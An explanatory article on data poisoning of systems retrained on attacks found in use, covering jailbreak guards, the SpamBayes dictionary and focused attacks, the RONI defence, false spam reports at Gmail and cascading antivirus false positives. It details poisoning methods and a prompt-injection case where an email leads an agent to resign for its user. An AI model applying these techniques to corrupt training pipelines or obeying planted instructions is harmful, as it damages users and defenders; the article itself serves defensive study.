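# Data poisoning of the attack examples used to retrain AI models

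## How models are retrained on attacks found in use

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Getting hostile material into most training sets takes some effort, but developers of spam filters, malware scanners, image classifiers and chatbots deliberately collect it. They gather the attacks that got past the current version of a model and train the next version on them. Attackers wrote much of that data, so they can influence what the next version learns.

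In a retraining loop, a developer repeatedly detects attacks on a model in use, stores and labels them, and trains the next version on them. An incident record is one stored attack or failure, with its label and whatever the developer knows about its origin.

### One record, from detection to release

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, built such a loop for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. They simulated the loop on a benchmark, so no outside attacker contributed to it, but a company could follow the same steps. One of the attack types they used, Skeleton Key, is a prompt that tells the model to answer harmful requests instead of refusing them, and to put the word "Warning" in front of each answer. Suppose a user sends this prompt to a deployed chatbot and the chatbot complies.

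The company first has to notice the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that it can recognise a jailbroken answer only after sending it, for instance because review is too slow to run while text streams to the user. In the benchmark, a second language model reviews the answers. At this step the outsider decides what to send, how often, and from how many accounts. Unlike an ordinary attacker, a poisoner hopes that the review catches the answer, since a prompt that nobody catches never reaches the training set.

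Next the company stores the prompt, the answer, the verdict and probably the account and the time. The outsider wrote the whole prompt, including any parts the jailbreak doesn't need. The account details don't reliably show how many people are sending prompts, because one person can buy many accounts. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview drawn from anti-abuse work at Google, describes black markets that routinely sell accounts and IP addresses.

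The record then needs a label, in this case "attack". In the benchmark, the reviewing model assigns the label. Other retraining loops take labels from antivirus tools or users' reports. When labels come from users' reports, the outsider can write both the content and its label.

One prompt is very little to train on, so Peng and colleagues use a language model to write many variants of the stored attack, a step called proliferation. The model first summarises the strategy in the example, then writes a new prompt in the same style for a different harmful purpose. The researchers generated 1,000 attempts for each strategy and found that more variants made the defence much better, which gives developers a reason to generate many. The outsider has no direct access to this step, but the variants imitate the outsider's text, so any quirk of wording that the language model treats as part of the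 style may appear in many of them.

The strongest of the five methods fine-tunes a guard, a separate classifier that reads each prompt before the chatbot does and blocks suspected attacks. The training set contains the observed jailbreaks, the variants, and harmless queries from WildChat, an open collection of what people typed into ChatGPT. Outsiders therefore wrote the harmless queries too, although two automatic tools had screened them for inappropriate content. Once the new guard is in service, anyone can send it prompts to find out what changed.

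After retraining on one observed example of each attack strategy, the guard cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6% on average. This is a strong argument for retraining on attacks found in use, but it also means that a single record can greatly influence the next version of the guard.

### Why developers keep retraining

A detector learns from past attacks, and it works on future ones only to the extent that they resemble the past. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses the term stationarity for the assumption that the data a model will meet follows the same distribution as the data it learned from. Attackers break this assumption on purpose. Bursztein describes underground services that test a malicious file against all the antivirus software, and others that repackage files, under warranty, until scanners no longer flag them. Attacks also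 change when financial incentives change. As the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, Google saw a surge of attempts to mine it on cloud computers obtained through free trials, stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts.

Harmless data also changes over time. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), mentions attack detectors in industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on operating data because the plant's normal readings shift. An organisation may retrain its spam filter every week. Jailbreak detectors also lose accuracy as jailbreaks change.

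The alternative would be a detector robust enough not to need retraining. Peng and colleagues are pessimistic about building one, and point to a state-of-the-art defence for language models that people publicly broke within hours of its release. OpenAI describes a deployed retraining loop for a browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company also expects adversaries to keep adapting and thinks a complete solution is unlikely. If so, developers will need retraining loops for as long as they run the models.

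### The attacker as the normal source

Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Retraining a model on attacks found in use gives the attacker part of that control. The real incidents they list involved a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-sharing service VirusTotal, all of which kept updating on material from outside.

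Excluding data from hostile people, an obvious remedy for poisoning, would remove nearly all of a collection of real attacks. Barreno and colleagues advise more generally that as the attacker's control over the data grows, the learner does best to ignore whatever the attacker may have tainted. Most training sets would lose only some of their data this way, but whoever wrote a phishing email is hostile, whether or not they were also thinking about the filter's next version. The developer would have to separate people who want an attack to work today from people who want to shape the next model. Some people want both, and the records that people with either aim leave can look identical.

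Developers can avoid part of the problem by generating the attacks themselves, as OpenAI mostly does. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its browser agent, and it trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that succeed. An in-house attacker may miss attacks that outsiders invent, although OpenAI reports that its attacker also found strategies absent from its human testing and from external reports. OpenAI also says it can feed techniques seen in real attacks into this process and emulate them, so outsiders still influence which techniques get attention. But emulating a technique should carry over less of the outsider's wording than training on the original text would, which seems a real improvement.

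### Poisoning, evasion and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input made to cause a model to err when the model is in use. Sending one is called evasion, and it leaves the model unchanged. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, so that it resists them.

Poisoning acts on training, so it changes the model's parameters and can affect people who never sent the model anything unusual. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, also distinguish attacks on training from attacks on a trained model, but note that if a model keeps learning while it runs, an attacker can slowly alter it by submitting crafted inputs. They describe such attacks as common in spam and network-intrusion detection.

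A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2017 in which researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed those images' labels. The resulting classifier gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. To use a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training data and later to the input that carries the trigger.

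Prompt injection places malicious instructions in content that an AI agent will read while working. In OpenAI's demonstration, an email in the user's inbox contains instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and resigns on the user's behalf. The attack doesn't change the model, and it doesn't affect another user's agent that never reads the email.

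These terms describe what a text does at a given moment, so several can apply to the same text. If a developer caught that email, stored it and trained a model on it, the injection would become training data, along with anything else its writer had put in the email.

### The classification of 2006

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems along three axes. Their running example was a network intrusion detector, but the axes apply to any detector, and most of the distinctions are still used under newer names.

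| Question | Terms of 2006 | Names in use today |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker influence training, or only send inputs? | Causative or exploratory | Poisoning, or evasion and probing |
| Does the system miss attacks, or raise false alarms? | Integrity or availability | False negatives or false positives |
| Is the aim one particular input, or a broad class? | Targeted or indiscriminate | Targeted poisoning, or general degradation |

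The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector passes as harmless, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. A backdoor that lets marked malware through is a causative integrity attack. In an indiscriminate causative availability attack, an attacker might make an intrusion detector reject so many legitimate connections that the administrator switches it off. Everything then gets through, including attacks, so causing false alarms can also help an attacker get in.

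The term "availability attack" has narrowed in meaning. In 2006 it covered any attack that caused so many false positives and false negatives that the system became unusable. Two years later, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, limited it to attacks that cause false positives. The narrower sense suits retraining loops better, where an availability attack is poisoning that makes a model reject or mishandle legitimate inputs.

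Barreno and colleagues also worked out what a causative attack costs against a deliberately simple detector. It treats as normal anything within a fixed radius of the average of its training data and flags the rest. At each retraining it admits only new points that the current version already accepts. The attacker wants it to accept some point well outside. So they place points at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target, wait for the average to move, and repeat from the new edge. If the attacker supplies all the data, moving the centre by *D* radii in *T* rounds, where *D* is above one, takes at least

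((*T* − 1) / (*T* − *D*))^(*T* − 1)

points. A shift of three radii needs 27 points in four rounds, but may need only 10 in ten rounds. Clean data raises the price. With *N* clean points present at the start, the attacker needs at least *N*(e^*D* − 1), or about 1,700 points to move the centre one radius against 1,000 clean ones. Real detectors are more complicated, but the result is a warning about one tempting safeguard. Admitting only data that looks normal does not stop a patient attacker, and more rounds of retraining make the attack cheaper.

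### Counting the attacker's share

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker controls. The figure means little unless readers know what was counted.

For example, a company might store 100 jailbreaks in a month, two of which (2%) were planted by an attacker. The planted two share a new trick, and the other 98 fall under nine familiar strategies. The company then has a language model write 1,000 variants for each of the ten strategies and adds 10,000 harmless queries. Together with the stored jailbreaks, this makes a training set of 20,100 examples. The two planted jailbreaks and their variants account for 1,002 of them, which is 5.0% of the training set and 9.9% of the examples labeled "attack". If the company had instead written 100 variants of each stored jailbreak, the attacker's share of the training set would have been 1.0%.

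The 5.0% is an upper limit, because the attacker controls the imitations only to the extent that they copy what the attacker planted. Still, the difference between 2% and 5% can matter. Barreno and colleagues cite a worst-case theorem by Kearns and Li that a learner can in general keep its error rate within ε only if the attacker's share of the training points stays below ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 5%, that threshold is about 4.8%. If the company counted records, it would put the attacker's share at 2%, well under the threshold, but the share of training examples could be as high as 5%, slightly over it.

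The size of the attack examples also matters. In one experiment by Nelson and colleagues, attack emails made up 2% of the messages but contained about 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the original dataset.

### Why a correct label is not enough

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker chooses the content of an example, but its label is correct. The invented example fits this definition, since every planted prompt was a jailbreak and the company labeled it as one. Vassilev and colleagues give malware as a realistic case, because attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms while antivirus signatures or other outside tools supply the labels.

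A label applies to the whole example and doesn't show the model which part makes it an attack. Suppose both planted jailbreaks open with a remark about a nursing exam, and the variants copy it. If no harmless query in the training set mentions nursing exams, the remark reliably predicts an attack, and the guard may learn to block on it and refuse nursing students' queries. A reviewer who checks each label would find nothing to correct. Peng and colleagues adjust their guard to keep its overall refusal rate unchanged, but that would probably not reveal the problem either, because so few queries mention nursing exams.

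Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters with emails that really were spam but were full of words that people use in legitimate mail. Training on these emails made ordinary mail look more like spam to the filters.

When the examples in a collection of attacks are correctly labelled, poisoning mostly helps an attacker who wants false alarms, because the model learns to associate whatever the examples contain with attacks. Making attacks pass as harmless is harder, and generally requires influence over the harmless examples or a wrong label. Nelson and colleagues allowed their attacker to add only emails labelled as spam, and noted that emails labelled as legitimate could support more powerful attacks that deliver spam to the inbox.

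## Spam filters retrained on incoming and reported mail

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, partly because it relies on machine learning alone. BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use much the same algorithm, although SpamAssassin combines it with hand-written rules that don't change with training. The researchers assumed that an organisation filters its staff's mail with SpamBayes and retrains the filter, perhaps weekly, on everything the staff receive.

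The attacker can send the organisation mail with any body text but can't choose the headers, and every message they send enters the training set labelled as spam. This is clean-label poisoning because the label is correct, since the messages are unsolicited mail from strangers and may contain ordinary advertising. Researchers later put the same labelling constraint on attackers of jailbreak detectors.

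### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words but also include pieces of headers and web addresses. It records only whether a token occurs in a message, and ignores order and repetition. For each token, it compares how common the token is in spam with how common it is in legitimate mail:

score = (*L* × *s*) / (*L* × *s* + *S* × *l*)

*S* and *L* are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and *s* and *l* are the numbers of each that contain the token. A score near 0 indicates legitimate mail, and a score near 1 indicates spam.

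Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word occurs in 50 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam. The word's spam score is 5/55, or about 0.09. An attacker then sends 101 messages that contain the word, and SpamBayes trains on them as spam. These make up 1% of the training set. The word now occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.68, even though every label is correct and the 50 legitimate messages are still in the training set.

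SpamBayes also pulls each score towards 0.5, most strongly for tokens that occur in few messages, so that one chance occurrence doesn't count for too much. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, his doctoral thesis, gives the default settings. If *n* training messages contain the token, the adjusted score is (0.5 + *n* × score) / (1 + *n*). The word in the example then moves from 0.10 to 0.67. Other words move much more or much less, depending mainly on how many legitimate messages contain them:

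| Messages containing the word before the attack | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after 101 attack messages |
|---|---|---|
| 50 legitimate, 5 spam | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 2 legitimate, 0 spam | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| 2,500 legitimate, 500 spam | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Rare words are the easiest for an attacker to turn into evidence of spam, but each one is unlikely to appear in the next legitimate email.

SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens with the most extreme scores from a message, ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines the rest into a message score between 0 and 1 using Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence. By default, the filter treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. An email with twenty usable tokens, all at 0.10, would score almost 0. If the attack moves all twenty to 0.67, the email scores about 0.85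 and becomes unsure. Nelson and colleagues regard that as nearly as bad as a false positive, because a filter saves little time for a user who has to search through a pile of unsure mail.

### The dictionary attack

Adding a word to an attack message doesn't affect the scores of other words, and raising a word's score almost never lowers the score of an email that contains it. Adding more words therefore doesn't weaken the attack, and the best attack message would contain every possible token. Nobody can send such a message, but one containing a whole dictionary is a fair approximation.

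The researchers tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in postings to Usenet, an internet discussion system. The Usenet list worked better because it includes slang and common misspellings. The researchers sampled inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on emails from the energy company Enron. When attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

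Nelson got 37% when he repeated the experiment for his thesis. A shorter Usenet list of 25,000 words produced 19%, the English dictionary 18%, and a simulated attack with every possible token 96%. He thought that even at the lower figures, most users would have no reason to keep the filter. That would help a spammer, because people see more advertisements when they switch off the filter or regularly search their spam folder for lost mail.

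The 1% is a share of messages. At that share, the Usenet attack messages still held about three times as many tokens as the clean data, about half the 6.4-fold excess mentioned earlier for 2%. These figures imply that an average clean message had fewer than 300 tokens, compared with 90,000 in an attack message. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested what seems an obvious remedy, limiting the number of tokens trained per message.

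Limiting message length would force an attacker to send more messages. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the collection exceeded 5,000 tokens, so a limit at that length would affect little legitimate mail, though Nelson warns that real mail may be longer because the collection lacks many of the original attachments. An attacker using the 25,000-word list would have to split each copy across five messages, and would need 505 messages, almost 5% of the total, to get each word into the training set 101 times. But each message would look more ordinary.

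There is little evidence that spammers have used the dictionary attack. Mason wrote that a technical report had described a very similar attack in 2004 and that he hadn't seen spammers use it since. Nelson's thesis reprints four emails from 2006 to 2010 that consist of unrelated words and advertise nothing. A spammer who only wanted to get past a filter would normally include something to sell, so poisoning is a plausible explanation, though faulty spamming software could also produce such emails. Nelson adds that nobody had observed enough of them to poison a large commercial filter.

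### Hiding one expected email

In the focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to block a particular email that the victim hasn't received yet. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep rival bids from reaching a customer. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the rivals, their products and their employees. Once the filter has trained on these messages, it counts those words as evidence of spam. The attack messages can be about as long as normal emails, so a length limit wouldn't catch them.

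The researchers picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and simulated an attacker who guessed some of the words in each. With 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. Wrong guesses barely weaken the attack. A word missing from the attack messages looks slightly less like spam afterwards, because more spam now lacks it, but the score of the word in the earlier example would only drop from 0.091 to 0.089.

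The attack looks much stronger in Nelson's thesis than in the 2008 paper. In the thesis, 101 attack messages against an inbox of 10,000 made the filter label the target email spam or unsure over 90% of the time when the attacker knew half its tokens. In the paper, 100 attack messages against a smaller inbox did so only 32% of the time. Nelson changed the simulation so that the attacker knew a fixed fraction of every target's tokens, instead of having a fixed chance of guessing each one. He also used only targets with more than 100 tokens, so short emails may be harder to suppress than the thesis's figure suggests.

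A victim will soon notice a dictionary attack, but may never notice that their filter blocked a bid they weren't expecting. *Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (2017) describes a similar attack on online elections, in which the attacker manipulates a voter's spam filter to silently block emails from the voting system. Election emails are probably good targets because organisers tend to send everyone nearly the same text, so an attacker could guess most of it in advance.

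### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which measures how much damage each message does before letting it into the training set. For every candidate message, the defender:

1. draws 20 messages at random from the existing pool as a miniature training set, and another 50 as a validation set;
2. trains one filter on the 20 messages and a second on the same 20 plus the candidate;
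3. runs both filters on the 50 validation messages and counts how many more mistakes the second one makes;
4. does this five times with fresh samples and averages the results;
5. discards the candidate if the average damage is too large.

A single message can noticeably change a filter if the training set has only 20 messages, but usually not if it has 10,000.

The researchers tested 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 dictionary messages. Each dictionary message made the second filter fail to recognise, on average, at least 6.8 legitimate emails that the first had recognised. For ordinary spam messages, the figure was never higher than 4.4. A threshold between the two figures rejected every dictionary message and no ordinary spam. However, the test was small, and the gap was only 2.4 emails out of roughly 25 legitimate ones in each validation set. The researchers called the experiment preliminary.

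Nelson later ran a larger version, with inboxes of about 1,000 messages and training and validation sets of 100 messages each. To set the threshold, he measured the effect of 50 messages from the existing training set and rejected any new message whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than their median. RONI again rejected every dictionary message, but it also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. When no attack was under way, these rejections lowered the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised from about 97% to 95%. They also raised the share of spam it caught from 80% to 87%, apparently because training on some ordinary messages does the filter more harm than good.

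RONI did poorly against focused attacks. It rejected only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's tokens, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. Most targets still failed to get through, even though attack messages made up only 1% of the training set:

| Share of the target's tokens known to the attacker | Targets classified as legitimate without RONI | Targets classified as legitimate with RONI |
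|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI's validation messages come from mail that has already arrived, so they don't include the future email that a focused attack targets. Spam full of a rival bidder's product names, for example, raises the spam scores of words that hardly any validation message contains, so RONI's two miniature filters make almost the same mistakes. An attacker who knows more of the target email also copies more of its everyday words, which do occur in the validation messages. This probably explains why RONI catches more of the better-informed attacks.

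Larger validation sets wouldn't help much unless they contained emails like the target. An organisation that knows which emails it must not lose could write examples and add them, but it would have to guess the attacker's target.

RONI also requires the defender to train several filters for every message. Nelson warns that it may reject new kinds of spam, which can look more like legitimate mail than like older spam. That is a serious drawback for a filter that is repeatedly retrained. And because RONI judges messages one at a time, an attacker might evade it by spreading a dictionary over many small messages, each doing too little damage to exceed the threshold. Later researchers designed attacks specifically to get past data filters.

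### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the attack messages in the training set and changing the filter's score thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail, but it tends to raise spam scores too. If spam still scores higher than legitimate mail after the attack, new thresholds might separate them.

The defender splits the training set in half, trains a filter on one half and uses it to score the other. For any threshold, the messages on the wrong side are spam that scores below it and legitimate mail that scores above it. The defender sets the lower threshold where spam makes up 5% of the messages on the wrong side, and the upper threshold where it makes up 95%. These thresholds replace the defaults of 0.15 and 0.9. A second version used 10% and 90%.

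In a preliminary test, the filter stopped classifying any legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages were only 1% of the training set. The user would then have to read through nearly all the spam to find the legitimate mail mixed in with it, which would largely serve the purpose of a spammer who wanted people to see advertisements.

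### When the attacker also supplies the label

Nelson also tested what happens when some attack messages enter the training set as legitimate mail. In his "pseudospam" attack, a spammer sends harmless text, such as passages copied from newspaper articles, under the same headers as the advertisements they plan to send later. Some recipients won't consider such a message spam, and if the filter trains on it as legitimate, the headers become evidence of legitimate mail. With pseudospam at about 1% of the training set, the filter classified more than 80% of the spammer's later advertisements as legitimate or unsure, compared with about 10% before the attack, but other spammers' mail was no more likely to get through.

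He then trained the filter on the same messages labelled as spam. As their number grew, the share of ordinary spam that the filter classified as legitimate or unsure rose to nearly 15%. Correctly labelled attack messages can therefore help some spam get through, although the effect was much weaker.

Large mail providers depend on labels from the public. *The War Against Spam*, an early account by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that Google's filters relied heavily on users clicking "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". The clicks helped determine the reputation of each sending address and domain, and fed a system that learned new classification rules. Anyone with an account could click, and spammers used software to create thousands of accounts. They got people to solve the puzzles meant to block automatic sign-ups. Some of these people were paid, and others didn't know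 they were helping spammers.

Unreported spam can also affect training. Users report only the filter's mistakes, so Google had to choose its examples of correctly handled mail from messages that nobody had reported. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it could enter the training set as legitimate mail. Taylor and colleagues mention that Google used several heuristics to reduce this problem but don't describe them.

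Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as not spam to mislead Gmail's classifier, and that Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't give the number of reports or say whether any attempt worked. His account is good evidence that attackers try to poison a filter in use, but much weaker evidence about how often they succeed, because the count can't include attempts that Google failed to recognise.

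False reports can also harm legitimate senders. Bursztein describes users of the message board 4chan leaving thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to push down CNN's app in the app stores, and a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. The equivalent attack on a spam filter would be to report a competitor's mail as spam, which could achieve the aim of the focused attack without the attacker having to guess words. Bursztein advises developers never to let feedback trigger a penalty directly, and to check first whether it is authentic and consistent with other signals.

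### Caps, comparisons and release tests

Bursztein recommends three countermeasures against attempts to shift a classifier. He gives no figures for how well they work, but the attacks above suggest what each would catch.

Developers should first make sure that a small group of users or IP addresses can't supply a large part of the training data. They can cap the number of examples per user, or give each further report from the same user less weight. These limits work against a few busy accounts, but not against an attacker who controls many accounts. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) examined four months of votes at a large web mail provider, where bots were voting "not spam" from compromised accounts. Their detection method found tens of thousands of fraudulent voters that had previously escaped notice. A cap wouldn't stop any of these voters if each voted only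 once. Requiring an established account wouldn't help much either, because compromised accounts have a real person's history.

Caps also discard some honest labels. Many users seldom report anything, so a few diligent people may supply a good part of those labels and exceed the cap. An organisation that trains on all incoming mail, as in the SpamBayes scenario, would have to cap senders instead of reporters, but an attacker could send the 101 messages of the dictionary attack from 101 addresses.

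The second countermeasure is to compare each new classifier with the previous one before relying on it. Developers can run the new version silently on live traffic to see where its classifications differ, try it on a fraction of users, or test it on past data. A dictionary attack would be obvious because a large share of legitimate mail would change category. The comparison could miss a focused attack, which might change how the classifier treats only one email in a million, and that email may not arrive until afterward.

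Comparing each new filter with the previous version can also miss slow changes. If an attacker adds half a percentage point to the error rate at each weekly release, every comparison looks harmless, but after twenty weeks the filter is ten points worse. The patient attack on Barreno and colleagues' simple detector worked in much the same way. Comparing the new filter with one from several months ago would reveal the total change, but ordinary mail and spam will have changed too, so the developer would have to work out how much of the difference is legitimate.

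The third countermeasure is a release test against a trusted set, a small collection of examples that the defender has checked and outsiders cannot add to. Bursztein calls it a golden dataset and wants it to contain representative attacks and normal content that a new classifier must classify correctly before launch. The correct answers stay the same from one release to the next, so gradual damage should eventually cause a failure. Because the test measures the combined effect of all the training data, it would probably also catch a dictionary attack spread over many small messages, which RONI might let through one by one.

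But a release test shares RONI's weakness against focused attacks, because it can only detect damage to the kinds of email in its trusted set. Suppose a poisoned filter blocks one legitimate email in 10,000, all of them bids from the same company. A trusted set of 1,000 randomly chosen legitimate emails would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one such bid. Even then, one mistake wouldn't hold up the release unless the developer demanded a perfect score.

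The trusted set also goes out of date. Taylor and colleagues report that the source and content of a determined spam campaign can change hourly. Refreshing the set automatically with recently reported mail would let attackers add mail to it, so staff have to check the additions, which limits how fast the set can grow. When a new classifier fails the test, the developer learns that something went wrong but not which records caused it. They can keep the old version in service while they look for those records, but that version wasn't trained on the newest spam.

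Bursztein also explains that Gmail combines several systems, including sender reputation, a large linear classifier and a deep-learning classifier, to make evasion harder. Combining them should also limit the damage from poisoning any one of them, though it helps less if they all learn from the same user reports.

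## Malware samples shared between antivirus companies

Antivirus companies get many of their malware samples from one another, so a mistake planted at one company can spread to its competitors. Researchers demonstrated a related weakness in systems meant to stop worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. These systems collected suspicious network traffic, looked for strings of bytes that much of it shared, and turned those strings into signatures, which are patterns that a defence blocks wherever they appear. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, planted pieces of ordinary web requests in traffic that such a system would treat as hostile, so that it would block legitimate visitors. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, showed that an attacker could also get a worm through. The attacker puts an unnecessary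 string in every early copy of the worm, waits for the system to make that string part of the signature, and then leaves it out of later copies so that they don't match.

Antivirus scanners also use signatures, and software writes many of them automatically from files labelled as malicious. A signature generator may be much simpler than a neural network, but it too generalises from labelled examples, so attackers can poison it.

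### How one company's verdict becomes another's label

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a file and have dozens of antivirus engines scan it. The Spanish company Hispasec opened it to the public in 2004, and it now belongs to Google. *Large scale malware collection*, by Canto, Dacier and colleagues, describes how it worked in 2008, when it had 36 engines and received almost a million files a month. VirusTotal normally sent a file to an antivirus company if the company's own engine had missed it and at least one other engine had flagged it. It also sent files that the company's engine had caught only with a generic pattern or a rule of thumb. Some companies set stricter conditions, such as a minimum number of detections or detections by particular competitors. Some companies still received 10,000 samples a day.

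No company can have analysts examine that many files. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) outlines Microsoft's automated system, which combined its own analysis of a file with other companies' verdicts and data on the file's reputation. The system then assigned a verdict and a malware family, and passed the result to a signature generator. A competitor's verdict could therefore help decide the label on a training example.

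When antivirus companies copy each other's verdicts, a wrong verdict looks better supported than it is. Suppose company A flags a harmless file by mistake. Company B flags any file with at least one detection, company C requires two, and company D requires three. B copies A, C then flags the file because it has two detections, and D flags it because it has three. The file now has four detections, all of which rest on A's mistake.

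Product tests gave antivirus companies a reason to copy each other's detections. Magnus Kalkuhl, an analyst at the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, explained in Securelist's *On the way to better testing* that testers might scan hundreds of thousands of files but could verify only some of them. They classified the rest partly by whether other scanners had flagged them. A product that correctly ignored a harmless file would lose points if enough competitors had flagged it.

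### Harmless files flagged in 2010

A German computer magazine tested how widely a false verdict would spread among antivirus engines. It created one harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to flag it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Months later, more than 20 engines flagged it.

Kaspersky Lab repeated the test with more files and presented the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. Its staff created 20 harmless programs, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times over the following days. Within ten days, other companies had flagged all ten falsely detected programs, and up to 14 companies had flagged the same one.

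The competitor ESET objected to how Kaspersky Lab presented the result. ESET's WeLiveSecurity article *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. Another had called them all "suspicious" rather than malicious, and only in its online scanner. Kalkuhl thought that overly aggressive heuristics probably explained some of the detections. He gave no results for the ten programs without false detections, which could have shown how many detections the heuristics explained.

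More worryingly, ESET's researchers also mentioned that at least two products had apparently flagged another trivial program made with the same compiler and settings as the test files. They wondered whether Kaspersky Lab's false detections had led someone to write a rule against that compiler's output. If so, the mistake had spread beyond the ten files to software that nobody had uploaded.

Later that year, a different file provided better evidence of copying. The antivirus company Panda Security had published a harmless program that let customers check their connection to its servers, and had deliberately set those servers to flag it. According to Panda Security's *automated false positives*, Kaspersky Lab's engine started detecting the program on 20 March 2010 as "Backdoor.Win32.Bredolab.djl", the name of an unrelated malware family. By mid-May, another 22 engines had flagged it, 14 of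 them under some version of the name Bredolab. Two kept the ending "djl". Companies analysing the file independently would probably not have chosen that name. Some companies sold several products or licensed engines from others, so the 22 engines reflected fewer than 22 separate decisions.

Boris Sharov, head of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified harmless files and told it they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at first, and half the products did a week later, although Dr.Web had never flagged them. Here the first wrong verdicts came from the products' own mistakes, so a false positive can spread without anyone planting it.

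Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley later published a joint statement, *Cascading false positives*, on Securelist. They agreed that scanning a file with many engines is a useful first step but a poor substitute for checking what the file does. By then Kaspersky Lab had publicly shown that one company's detection could end up in its competitors' products.

### Altered copies of legitimate software

The 2010 test files were useless programs, so blocking them harmed nobody. In 2012 and 2013, someone distributed altered copies of widely used software.

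Kaspersky Lab was among the companies affected. *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, by its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky, gives the company's account. Over several months in 2012, it received several dozen slightly modified copies of the programs used to run the Steam gaming service, Mail.ru's game centre and the Chinese messaging service QQ. The files came through VirusTotal and other exchanges. Someone had inserted pieces of malicious code, apparently where automated systems would look for it, and the company judged the files malicious and stored them. In November, the makers of the genuine programs released updates, which Kaspersky Lab's system flagged because they closely resembled files in its malware database.

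According to *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013), on 6 March 2013 Microsoft's systems received hundreds of clean files into which someone had inserted fragments of antivirus companies' own detection patterns. Microsoft's automation mistook the files for disguised malware and generated signatures for them. It drew some of the signatures from the original, harmless code, so they also matched the genuine programs. The next day, Microsoft's products wrongly detected a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility. The mistakes affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft took up to eight hours to correct them.

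Both companies made the kind of mistake that the dictionary attack on SpamBayes exploits. Kaspersky Lab had reason to call its files malicious, since they contained malicious code, but its software also recognised the parts they shared with the genuine programs. Microsoft's files led to the same result, though their label is more debatable because a fragment of a detection pattern isn't necessarily dangerous.

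Other companies also found altered files. Batchelder told Reuters that his team eventually found thousands. Avast found altered network drivers in several language versions. AVG's former chief technology officer said bad samples came in waves, usually four a year for about four years, with the last at the beginning of 2013. The samples stopped causing trouble after AVG introduced special filters and improved its detection engine.

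Microsoft saw a second series of about 2,000 files with meaningless content, starting at the end of April 2013. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the sender was looking for weaknesses in how companies write signatures. Many companies flagged the files and passed them on, although customers had never encountered them. Two of the files ended up in the August test set of AV-Test, an organisation that compares antivirus products. A product could therefore lose points for ignoring an attacker's junk files, which gave its maker another reason to add a useless detection.

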